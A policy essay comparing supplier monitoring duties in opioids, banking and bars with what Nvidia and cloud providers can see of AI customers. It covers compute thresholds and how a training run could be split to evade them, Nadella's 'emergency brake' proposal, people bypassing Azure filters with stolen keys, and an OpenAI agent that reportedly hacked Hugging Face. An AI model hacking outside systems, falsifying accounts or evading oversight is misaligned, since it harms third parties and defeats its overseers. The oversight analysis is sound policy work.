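US law requires opioid wholesalers, which sell to pharmacies rather than patients, to watch for orders that suggest the pills are going to addicts and dealers. Banks must watch for customers who may be laundering money, and in most US states bars can be liable for damage done by drunk customers they kept serving.

### Opioid wholesalers

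Oxycodone and similar opioids are useful for severe pain, but they are addictive and an overdose can kill. Every company, pharmacy and doctor that handles them in the United States must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and wholesalers may sell only to others on the register. Barbara Keenan (2025) explained in the federal appeals court ruling *City of Huntington v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation* that wholesalers must also run a system for spotting suspicious orders, meaning those that are unusually large or frequent, or that differ greatly from the normal pattern. They must report these orders to the DEA, which made clear in 2007 that wholesalers must not ship them either.

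The DEA left each wholesaler to decide how large an order was too large. Three companies supply about 90% of US opioids, and each set its limits differently. AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) multiplied a pharmacy's average monthly order over the previous four months by three, so a pharmacy that had been buying 10,000 pills a month could order 30,000 before staff reviewed its orders. Cardinal Health allowed each pharmacy four times the average for pharmacies of its size. McKesson multiplied a pharmacy's past purchases by a number it chose. Staff then decided which of the orders above the limit were suspicious.

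The drug distributors reported very few suspicious orders. Between 2007 and 2011, one pharmacy in Cabell County, West Virginia, went over AmerisourceBergen's limit 775 times, and the company reported 16 of those orders. According to the Justice Department's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement*, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado over five years and reported 16, all connected to one customer it had recently dropped.

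The wholesalers also raised the limits. Keenan's ruling describes an AmerisourceBergen employee who warned pharmacies when they were close to their limits, so that they could ask for an increase and avoid a batch of reports to the DEA. The company raised one pharmacy's limit because the pharmacy's main business was opioids. Less than a year later, the DEA stopped that pharmacy from buying opioids.

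The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018) found that a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, had received nearly 9 million opioid pills in two years, enough for each of the town's 406 residents to take 30 a day.

The DEA had concentrated on wholesalers since 2005 because it could not keep up with individual doctors and pharmacies. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle allegations about its monitoring, and $150 million in 2017 to settle allegations that it had continued much the same practices. The second settlement also required McKesson to suspend sales of controlled drugs from distribution centres in four states and hire an independent monitor. McKesson had reported more orders after an earlier DEA reprimand, and by 2013 it was raising fewer limits.

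### The $21 billion settlement

Thousands of states, counties and cities also sued over the cost of addiction. In 2022 the three wholesalers, without admitting wrongdoing, finalised a settlement of up to $21 billion over 18 years, or up to about $390 million a year each on average. Including settlements with drug makers and pharmacy chains, the national total could exceed $50 billion, according to Newsday.

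The settlement also set up an independent clearing house that combines the three wholesalers' shipment data, so a pharmacy can no longer stay under each one's limit by splitting its orders among them. It also gives sales staff no say in which orders count as suspicious.

Lawful patients have borne some of the burden. The New York Times reported in March 2023 that pharmacists were also running into the wholesalers' limits on other controlled drugs, including medicines for anxiety and attention deficit disorder, and that the wholesalers would not tell them what the limits were. In a statement to The Record, which Legal Newsline carried, AmerisourceBergen's spokesperson described the job as a "legal and ethical tightrope" between supplying medicine and preventing abuse.

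### Huntington goes to trial

By 2017, more than one in ten residents of Huntington and Cabell County were or had been addicted. The city and county took the three wholesalers to trial for public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably harms the public, such as polluting a river. They asked for $2.5 billion to spend over 15 years on treatment and prevention.

In July 2022, Judge David Faber ruled for the wholesalers. He held that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the sale of prescription drugs, that the wholesalers only had to avoid pharmacies that were practically part of the illegal trade, and that doctors, pharmacists and dealers had come between the shipments and the harm. In October 2025, Keenan and two other appeals judges overturned the decision and sent the case back to him. They held that supplying too many opioids could be a public nuisance in West Virginia and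 that Faber had misread the wholesalers' duty.

Judge Faber ruled for the wholesalers again in November 2026. He reasoned that doctors had prescribed more opioids in good faith, and that wholesalers received bulk orders and never saw the prescriptions (Jenkins 2026, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*). The local governments had argued that the companies should have looked harder at pharmacies with large orders (Beck 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn't prove opioid flood was a 'public nuisance,' judge rules*). The governments' lawyer said they would appeal.

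Faber's argument has some merit, since good-faith prescriptions were a major source of the pills. But the wholesalers had access to data on who was prescribing the pills, which is hard to reconcile with the argument. Two doctors in the county together prescribed more than 24 million doses and eventually lost their licences, and the wholesalers supplied pharmacies that routinely filled those doctors' prescriptions.

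The regulator needed only evidence of large orders and missing reports to fine McKesson. Huntington, which sought $2.5 billion, also had to show that the wholesalers' failures had caused its addiction problem, several steps down the supply chain. Anyone suing a chip maker over a customer's AI system would have the same difficulty, and Nvidia could use Faber's reasoning almost unchanged, because it too fills bulk orders without seeing what users do.

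### Banks

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws, US banks must verify who their customers are, keep records of transactions, run a programme to prevent money laundering and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Suppose a florist who usually deposits $3,000 in cash a week starts depositing $9,500 every day. The bank must file a report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime. It usually has 30 days to file, it must not tell the florist, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report.

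The words "reason to suspect" matter because a test of actual knowledge would give banks a reason not to look into what their customers are doing. They remove that incentive, and a bank that fails to look is already breaking the law.

The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Executives had ordered that budgets not rise from year to year, and the bank postponed or cancelled work on its monitoring to save money. Regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns.

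Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One of them gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, found that one launderer often carried cash into branches in bags, and that the bank left his name out of more than 500 reports of large cash transactions. Fortune (2024) reported that one manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL."

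The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it and limited its growth (OCC, 2024). The Federal Reserve also imposed requirements on the bank (Banking Dive).

| Agency | Penalty | What else it imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $1.89 billion | An independent monitor for three years |
| FinCEN | $1.3 billion | A monitor for four years, and a search of old transactions for missed reports |
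| Comptroller of the Currency | $450 million | A cap on the growth of the US retail bank |
| Federal Reserve | $123.5 million | A new US compliance office, and proof of adequate funding for it before any dividends |

The agencies counted some of the money towards more than one penalty, so the total was about $3.1 billion. The growth cap may hurt the bank more than the penalties in the long run, because the bank loses business to competitors for as long as the cap lasts.

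Most of the Justice Department's penalty against TD Bank did not depend on how much harm the launderers had done, so prosecutors did not have to trace any overdoses to the bank. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that the law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks a working anti-money-laundering programme, and that the department had never asked for the maximum before. It counted every day from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023, which made 3,591 days and a fine of about $1.8 billion. A 20% discount for partial cooperation reduced the fine to $1.43 billion, and the bank also forfeited $452 million.

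### Customers the banks drop

Checking customers costs money, and a bank can avoid the cost by closing accounts. Suppose a Minneapolis shop that sends money to Somalia for local families earns its bank $4,000 a year. If properly reviewing the shop costs $10,000 a year, the bank loses money on the account even if it is sure the owner is honest. Critics call it "de-risking" when a bank drops a whole group of customers like this without judging each one.

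The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed banks about companies that transfer money for their customers. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that 40 of the 86 banks that served such companies had closed at least one of these companies' accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons connected with money laundering. Common reasons were that the company hadn't supplied enough information and that checks made the account unprofitable. Some banks also said these companies attracted closer attention from regulators. Too few of the surveyed banks served such companies for GAO to generalise to all US banks.

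In 2018, the GAO had published a stronger result from the same survey for the region along the Mexican border. An estimated 80% of banks there, plus or minus 11 percentage points, had limited or refused accounts for customers at high risk of money laundering because those customers drew heavier oversight. Money transfer companies serving Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia all reported losing accounts or facing restrictions.

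In Britain, the IEA, a free-market think tank, reported that banks closed 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from 45,000 in 2016–17. New money-laundering rules took effect in 2017. Banks closed 170,000 of the accounts because they could not rule out that the customers were involved in financial crime. Some of those customers were presumably criminals, and other changes over the same five years could explain some or all of the increase.

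Researchers disagree about how far anti-money-laundering rules caused banks to cut off customers. Nance, Tsingou and Kay (2021), in *Heat versus Light*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, examined interviews, news coverage and data on financial flows. They agreed that banks had cut off some regions and sectors, but found significant reason to doubt that enforcement was the cause. They pointed to other possible causes, including new competition from financial technology firms and tighter rules on banks' capital.

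The U.S. Treasury (2023) named profitability as the main reason banks drop customers. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the Treasury's idea of profitability includes the cost of the checks that the rules require. If a bank closes the Minneapolis shop's account because it loses $6,000 a year on it, both profitability and the rules explain the decision. Small money transfer firms and charities working in dangerous countries were among the worst affected.

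### Bars

More than 40 US states have "dram shop" laws, set by statute or court decision, which make bars answer for harm their drunk customers cause. Typically, a bar is liable if it serves someone who is visibly drunk or underage and that customer then injures someone else. The victim can sue the bar as well as the customer.

After a drunk-driving crash, the bar is often the only party with enough money to compensate the victim. Texas requires drivers to carry only $30,000 of insurance for each person injured, which would cover little of a lifetime of care. In 1999 a man who had been drinking at a New Jersey football stadium caused a crash that paralysed a two-year-old girl. In 2005 a jury awarded her family $135 million, most of it against Aramark, the company that ran the beer stands. An appeals court overturned the verdict, and the family later settled for about $25 million.

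A 2011 review for the US Community Preventive Services Task Force covered 11 studies of these laws. The median estimate was that they cut alcohol-related road deaths by 6.4%, with estimates ranging from 3.7% to 11.3%. Drunk-driving crashes killed about 12,400 Americans in 2023, so a cut of that size nationwide would save roughly 800 lives a year.

Most of the studies compared states over time and controlled statistically for other influences, such as beer taxes and the legal drinking age. None was a randomised trial. Many states also tightened several drink-driving rules in the 1980s, when public opinion was turning against drunk drivers, so it is hard to be sure that the studies separated the effects of these changes.

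Evidence from Texas helps with that problem because it has precise dates. Alexander Wagenaar and Harold Holder examined crashes there after two widely publicised lawsuits against bars, filed in 1983 and 1984. Single-vehicle night-time crashes that caused injuries, which often involve drink, fell by 6.5% after the first lawsuit and by another 5.3% after the second. The cases had not yet produced a payment, so the fear of being sued was apparently enough to reduce crashes.

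Texas later exempted bars from liability for a sale by their staff if the bar requires them to take approved training, they take it, and the bar hasn't encouraged them to break the rules. But bars still serve a lot of drunk people. When researchers in the Midwest sent actors pretending to be drunk into bars and shops in the early 2000s, the staff sold them alcohol on 79% of visits.

Bars have to insure themselves against liability for drunk customers, and sober customers share the cost, mostly through higher prices. From 2017, South Carolina required places that serve alcohol after 5 p.m. to carry $1 million of liability insurance, and a bar that was only slightly to blame for a crash could have to pay nearly all the damages. Owners blamed the premiums when bars and music venues closed, and the legislature eased the rules in 2025.

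### Takata's own fault

Takata, a Japanese company that was one of the world's largest airbag makers, had to pay for a defect in its own product. Its airbag inflators used ammonium nitrate, a chemical that can break down after years of heat and humidity. Some of the inflators then exploded with too much force and fired pieces of metal at drivers and passengers. They have killed at least 28 people in the United States, where carmakers had to recall about 67 million of them.

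Takata pleaded guilty in 2017 to deceiving carmakers with false test data. Its own component was defective, so the component supplier rule could not protect it, regardless of what it knew about the drivers.

Takata's $1 billion penalty consisted of a $25 million fine, $125 million for injured people and $850 million for carmakers. The company filed for bankruptcy in June 2017, and a rival bought most of its business for about $1.6 billion without taking on liability for the old inflators.

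The carmakers paid for most of the rest. They replaced the inflators, recovered only a fraction of the cost from Takata, and agreed to pay car owners about $1.5 billion for lost value and inconvenience. Injured people could claim from the $125 million fund and a trust set up in the bankruptcy, or sue the carmaker, which is liable for a defective part in its own car. Dram shop laws let victims collect from the supplier when the customer can't pay. Takata's victims instead needed its customers to answer for a supplier that couldn't pay, and were fortunate that Honda and Toyota were richer than Takata.

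### Would the same duties suit computing?

Unlike Takata, which only had to make a sound product, drug wholesalers, banks and bars have to judge their customers. This is reasonable for three reasons. They see individual orders for pills, transfers or drinks. The warning signs are well known, such as a village pharmacy ordering millions of pills, a stranger with bags of cash, or a customer who can't stand up. And regulators can check on them afterwards, using the DEA's records of opioid shipments, the files that bank examiners read, or undercover visits to bars.

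Nvidia also sees orders from the companies that buy from it directly, but it can learn less from them than a drug distributor can from a pharmacy's orders. 406 people can need only so many painkillers, while there is no obvious limit to how much computing a cloud company can rent out. If Nvidia copied AmerisourceBergen's formula, a neocloud that had been buying 1,000 GPUs a month would trigger an alert when it ordered more than 3,000, but it might only have signed a contract with Meta. A scammer who rented eight of those GPUs from the neocloud would never appear in Nvidia's order records.

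Smuggling is different because its warning signs are fairly well known. A newly founded company that orders thousands of chips but has no data centre to put them in is suspicious in much the same way as the pharmacy in Kermit. The US Commerce Department can also ask to see where the chips went. A duty to report suspicious orders would therefore fit export controls, under which Nvidia can already face penalties. It would do little to stop an American buyer who pays for the chips, installs them and rents them to somebody dangerous.

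A cloud provider is closer to a bank. It has a continuing account with each customer, knows how many GPUs the customer is using and when, and can stop the service. It also knows many signs of a dishonest customer, such as a false name or a string of stolen credit cards, because fraudsters cheat cloud companies too. How much more it can observe depends on the technical details of the service.

Dangerous customers are harder to spot when they use a real name and payment card. A developer training an ordinary chatbot and one training a model that could help with cyberattacks may use the same number of chips in the same way. Misalignment is even harder to detect, because the provider sees only an honest customer using its servers as usual. Neither the industry nor any regulator has an agreed list of warning signs for misalignment, so a law that punished providers for missing them would punish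 them for something they had no clear way to avoid.

Contracts can also stop a cloud provider from monitoring its customer's activity, as CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI does. A US bank could not lawfully agree to that, even with its biggest depositor, because it must monitor transactions whatever the customer prefers. Cloud providers have no such general duty, although some proposals would give them one modelled on banks' customer checks.

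They don't appear to have anyone like a bank examiner either. Experience in other industries suggests that examiners are necessary but not enough. TD Bank's examiners warned it for years before anyone imposed a serious penalty. The House Energy and Commerce Committee found that the DEA had data on opioid shipments but failed to use it effectively. If a law required cloud providers to report suspicious customers and no agency read the reports, each company would probably just set up a department to file a lot of them.

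Suppliers' checks can also fail because rejected customers go to competitors. When one wholesaler dropped a suspect pharmacy in West Virginia, another often took it on. Similarly, a scammer whom Amazon turns away can try a neocloud that needs the income. The opioid settlement dealt with this by pooling the three wholesalers' data, which was practical because they had about 90% of the market. Pooling would probably be harder for computing, which is available from many more sellers in many more countries.

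A bank-style fine would at least avoid the problem that defeated Huntington, because the government would have to show only that a provider had failed to check its customers. At TD Bank's rate of $500,000 a day, a provider without a working programme for checking customers would owe about $183 million a year. That is a little over 1% of CoreWeave's annualised third-quarter revenue. CoreWeave is already losing money and would want to avoid the fine, but it would barely affect Amazon.

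Larger fines would lead cloud providers to drop more legitimate customers, as banks do. A small laboratory that rents GPUs to design vaccines might set off the same alarms as someone designing a pathogen, and it might pay the provider only $20,000 a year. If the provider feared a penalty in the billions, closing the account would be cheaper than hiring a biologist to check the laboratory's work.

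## Can infrastructure providers detect and stop harmful use, and when have they done so?

Cloud companies can report dangerous customers, as banks do, only if their records show which customers are dangerous. Those records show fairly well how much computing a customer uses, but much less about what the customer uses it for.

### What the records show

Nvidia knows who ordered its chips, how many they ordered and where it shipped them, but it learns little after that. In December 2025 it announced software that reports on the health and power use of a customer's GPUs. Data centre operators choose whether to install it, and an operator that wanted to hide something presumably wouldn't install it.

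A cloud provider sees more than a chip maker because the customer's work runs on its machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of what providers can observe, based on their privacy policies and six interviews with them.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet address | Yes | False or stolen details |
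| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult |
| Activity across the cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Change how the work runs, probably making it slower |
| Activity inside each machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Change how the work runs, probably making it slower |
| The work itself | Code and data | Normally not | No need to |

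Cloud providers generally promise to look at customers' data only when needed to keep the machines running or when the law compels them. Few hospitals or banks would rent their servers without that promise.

A provider can still estimate how much computing a customer has done:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × seconds in use × share of top speed achieved

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second. A customer running 40,000 of them for 90 days at 34% of top speed would perform just over 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching this threshold would take closer to 60,000 chips. On either figure, very few customers could reach it, and the provider could identify them from its invoices.

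The total is only an upper limit on the size of any one project, because the customer might have split the chips among many small ones. Patterns of activity help show how the chips were used. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly steady rate for weeks, exchange data with one another in regular patterns, and send little to the internet. A chatbot's servers exchange data with the internet all day and get busier when its users are awake.

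Software can sort jobs by these patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, it told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a few types of machine, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify.

Software that correctly classifies 95% of each kind of job could still produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 large jobs in one month are training runs that customers should have reported. The software would flag nine or ten of those runs and about 500 other jobs, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, using the software to check the declarations, and having people follow up on doubtful cases.

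A customer could also split a training run between providers. If a developer ran a quarter of a 10^26-operation run on each of four clouds, one after another, no provider would record more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer that rents 40,000 chips for three weeks is worth questioning even if it then leaves.

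Later work has made splitting a training run somewhat easier. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on machines spread over three continents, using a method that let the machines exchange data only occasionally. The model was far smaller than the leading ones, so this example does not show that a developer could hide a frontier training run this way.

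Confidential computing could either help or hinder monitoring. It keeps a customer's code and data encrypted in a protected part of the chip, where even the provider cannot read them. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will use it to prove particular facts, such as that they ran a certain safety test, without revealing anything else, though they note that nobody had fully tested this in real data centres. But if a customer uses it without proving anything, the provider could not read that customer's files even if it suspected misuse and its contract allowed it to look.

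### Spotting harmful use of a finished model

Suppose a scammer downloads a free model and rents a server with eight GPUs to write 100,000 personalised messages of 200 tokens each. If the server produces 2,000 tokens a second, the job will take under three hours and cost about $60. A marketing company that wrote 100,000 honest messages would use the same power, send the same traffic and get the same bill.

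A large training run stands out because few customers need that many chips. Most harmful uses of a finished model need very few, and they differ from harmless uses mainly in the content of the text or images. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as "highly feasible" because the provider controls the machines. They found that providers cannot yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If a government announced that a certain free model could help people make a virus, a cloud provider could not search its customers' rented servers for copies.

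Providers catch some misuse by detecting stolen credit cards, and some in other ways. If someone uses a rented server to attack thousands of outside computers, the traffic looks unusual, and victims complain to whoever owns the internet address. Providers can also match stored files against digital fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. US law requires them to report such images when they learn of them, but not to search for them. None of these methods would catch a customer who pays with their own card and asks a model how to make a pathogen more contagious.

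The same signs could reveal some misalignment. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face. A host might notice such an attack in the traffic leaving its servers, but it would not know whether a person had ordered it. The host would not see this sign if an agent falsified its own user's accounts, because nothing unusual would leave the server.

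A provider sees much more when it runs the model itself. Customers of Microsoft's Azure can request text or pictures from models that Microsoft hosts, and these requests pass through its filters. In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that people had stolen customers' access keys and bypassed the filters, and were selling access to others. Buyers made fake sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft revoked the access, sued in December and named four people in February 2025. The thieves were using services that Microsoft's customers paid for, so stopping them protected its business as well as the celebrities.

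### Stronger models from less computing

Monitoring large training runs makes most sense if the most dangerous models need the most computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cast doubt on that link in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A cloud provider that looked only for runs above that level would have missed those models.

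Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example of a model improving without a bigger initial training run. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored almost identically at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The model spends much of this stage producing answers, so from outside the stage probably looks more like ordinary use than the first one does.

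Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation somewhat more credible, since companies don't often ask for rules that would affect them more than their competitors.

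A customer could reach 10^25 operations with about 4,000 H100s in 90 days. At $2.50 per chip per hour, that would cost about $22 million, which many more companies can afford. Checking customers at that level would give providers more of them to review, most of them harmless, and would still miss a scammer using eight GPUs.

A user of the forum LessWrong called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring computing (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26. If Nesov is right, a size threshold would still catch the largest models but miss others that are only slightly less capable.

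Providers may identify leading AI developers more reliably by counting each customer's total computing than by looking for one enormous training run. Even a developer that keeps every training run under 10^26 operations needs many chips for experiments and for serving its users, and McCandlish still describes computing as an important foundation of AI research. A provider could therefore recognize such a developer from its total bill and ask about its safety tests.

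### What the chief executives say

In August 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, advised developers to pace themselves if they felt out of control. In September he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, as Dina (2026) reported in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The same month he told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that if AI companies really had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

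Huang did not think they were in that position. TechSpot quotes him calling them "companies with agency" that can decide not to launch an unsafe product, and arguing that existing laws are enough. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also supported outside auditors.

In October, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied, though he said he would talk to the customer first (*Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). He added, "We don't run other people's companies," and said Nvidia limits how far it judges how customers use a general-purpose technology. He also said the current level of concern about AI was unwarranted.

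Huang's answer goes further than anything in Nvidia's standard terms, but it would be hard to hold him to it. He named no test for deciding when a developer is unsafe, and Nvidia does not run its customers' safety tests. A company that already had 300,000 GPUs could keep training on them, and could probably rent more from a cloud provider unless Nvidia was willing to threaten that provider too.

The cost to Nvidia of cutting off a customer would depend on the customer. A developer that bought 5% of its data centre products would account for $5.4 billion of sales a quarter at October's rate, but while chips are scarce, other buyers would take those products. Cutting off OpenAI would be riskier once OpenAI's Ohio leases begin, because a lack of new chips could help push OpenAI into default and trigger Nvidia's guarantee.

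Nvidia has dropped many customers, probably mainly because of export controls. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers who build unsafe*, reported that Nvidia drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan in 2025. Its stricter checks left more than half of its previous customers in the region unable to buy. No comparable case has come to light in which Nvidia refused a buyer because its AI was dangerous.

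Huang's preferred remedy is faster development of technology for containing and monitoring AI. Nvidia has been building a team to check AI agents before companies deploy them, and Dina points out that Nvidia sells containment products. The technology can still be useful, and a chip maker that sells safety tools has a reason to make them work, but it has much less reason to tell a customer not to build the system at all.

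In October, Nvidia also promised $250 million over five years for AI safety research in the UK, provided as time on advanced computers. Researchers at Oxford, University College London and elsewhere will study safeguards and ways to control AI agents. At $2.50 per GPU per hour, that would keep about 2,300 GPUs running continuously for five years, which is a lot for university researchers. Nvidia made about $250 million in profit every eight hours in the October quarter. The gift shows that Nvidia is willing to pay for research that might make AI safer, but it does not require the company to turn away any sales.

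Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has gone further than Huang in accepting that advanced AI may be dangerous. In September he supported deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. In October he called for an "emergency brake" that would let an authorised person pause or shut down a model mid-task. He wrote that companies should assume any model they use is compromised and should not rely on its maker's assurances (Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026)).

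The authorised person in Nadella's proposal would work for the company using the model. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) lists his seven principles, which also include keeping tamper-proof records, constantly testing whole systems and quickly telling people affected by a failure. All seven concern how a company runs AI on its own systems, and none would have Microsoft stop a cloud customer that ignores the others.

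Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". This is sensible advice for a bank that uses another company's chatbot. It also suits Microsoft, which sells many of the tools a company would need to follow the advice. It leaves most of the responsibility with the customer.

### Amazon and Parler

AWS hosted Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. Between mid-November 2020 and early January 2021, AWS staff sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Parler told AWS that it had a backlog of about 26,000 reports from users. AWS could see the problem without inspecting Parler's servers, because anyone with an account could read the posts.

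On 6 January 2021 a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Google removed Parler from its app store on 8 January, and Apple did the same on 9 January. That same day, a group of Amazon employees publicly called on the company to drop Parler, and AWS told Parler that it would suspend its service. AWS did so at the end of 10 January, four days after the riot and about eight weeks after its first complaint.

Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. AWS cited its right to suspend a customer that broke its rules. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler came back online in mid-February with another host.

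Even if Parler had been paying AWS $1 million a month, that would have been less than 0.03% of AWS's 2020 revenue of about $45 billion. AWS also had little reason to fear lawsuits over posts on Parler, since Section 230 would probably have protected it.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system had been running since 2022. Leaked Microsoft documents obtained by the reporters showed about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands.

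By May 2025, Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's work for Israel for more than a year, and Microsoft had fired some of them. That month, the company announced that a review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September, seven weeks after the story appeared, it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The investigators reviewed Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, without reading the unit's files, and found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's story.

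A provider can therefore sometimes learn enough to act without looking at a customer's data. Storing that much data for an intelligence agency was at least a reason to ask questions, and Microsoft's staff had helped the unit set up the system. Microsoft already had much of this information when its May review found nothing wrong.

Microsoft lost little revenue. The Guardian had reported that Israel's military bought about $10 million of engineering support from Microsoft in the first months of the war in Gaza, while Microsoft's revenue was $282 billion in the year to June 2025. Microsoft also kept its other work for the ministry. The unit reportedly moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the story and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

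### Grok's images

Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok posted many of the images publicly on X, so xAI's suppliers could have known about them without access to its data.

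On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

No infrastructure provider appears to have suspended xAI or threatened to. One reason is that xAI was mainly its own host, with data centres in Memphis. Musk said in 2024 that xAI had trained an earlier version of Grok on 24,000 GPUs rented from Oracle. Microsoft and Oracle also offered Grok models to their business customers, and neither appears to have dropped them over the images. Doing so would have put pressure on xAI but would not have stopped the images, because X's image tool was a separate product.

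Nvidia was better placed to press xAI because it sold the company most of its chips. On 6 January, while Grok was producing the images, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors including Nvidia, and that its data centres held the equivalent of more than a million H100s. At $25,000 each, those would cost about $25 billion. There is no public sign that Nvidia delayed a shipment. A delay would have slowed xAI's next model, but Grok would have kept running on the chips xAI already had.

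### What made providers act

| Case | What the provider could see | What came just before it acted | Time taken | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | Public posts | Capitol riot; Google and Apple removed the app | Eight weeks from AWS's first complaint | Probably under 0.03% of AWS's revenue |
| Unit 8200 | Its own invoices, documents and messages | Newspaper investigation and staff protests | Seven weeks from publication; about three years from the start of storage | Tiny share of Microsoft's revenue |
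| Stolen Azure keys | Requests to models it hosted | Its own discovery | Five months until it sued | None, since the thieves weren't paying |
| Grok | Public images | No supplier is known to have acted | Not applicable | Billions of dollars of chip sales, and Nvidia's shares in xAI |

When providers have cut off paying customers, publicity best explains the timing. AWS complained to Parler for weeks without suspending it, then acted within four days of the January 6 Capitol attack, which dominated the news. Microsoft changed its conclusion about the Israeli military after journalists published details of the military's surveillance system. No court or regulator ordered either company to act, and neither faced an obvious risk of owing damages.

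The law also mattered because both companies' contracts let them stop the service. Parler's lawsuit would have been much stronger if it had negotiated a contract like OpenAI's with CoreWeave, which doesn't let CoreWeave suspend service over suspected misuse.

Staff probably had some influence, but protests alone did not change Microsoft's policy for more than a year. Employees may have done more by leaking facts than by demonstrating, since leaks gave the journalists much of their evidence. At Amazon, employees made their demand on the same day as the decision and after Google had acted, so it is hard to tell whether the demand made a difference. There is little evidence that other customers threatened to leave either company.

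The amount of money at stake may matter too. Both providers gave up customers they could easily afford to lose, while no supplier is known to have risked its business with xAI. But that comparison can't settle the question, because xAI owned its main data centres, so no supplier could switch off Grok the way AWS switched off Parler. A better test would be a case where a leading developer does something alarming on rented servers, and the host depends on its money but is free to suspend it. No such case appears to have happened in public yet.

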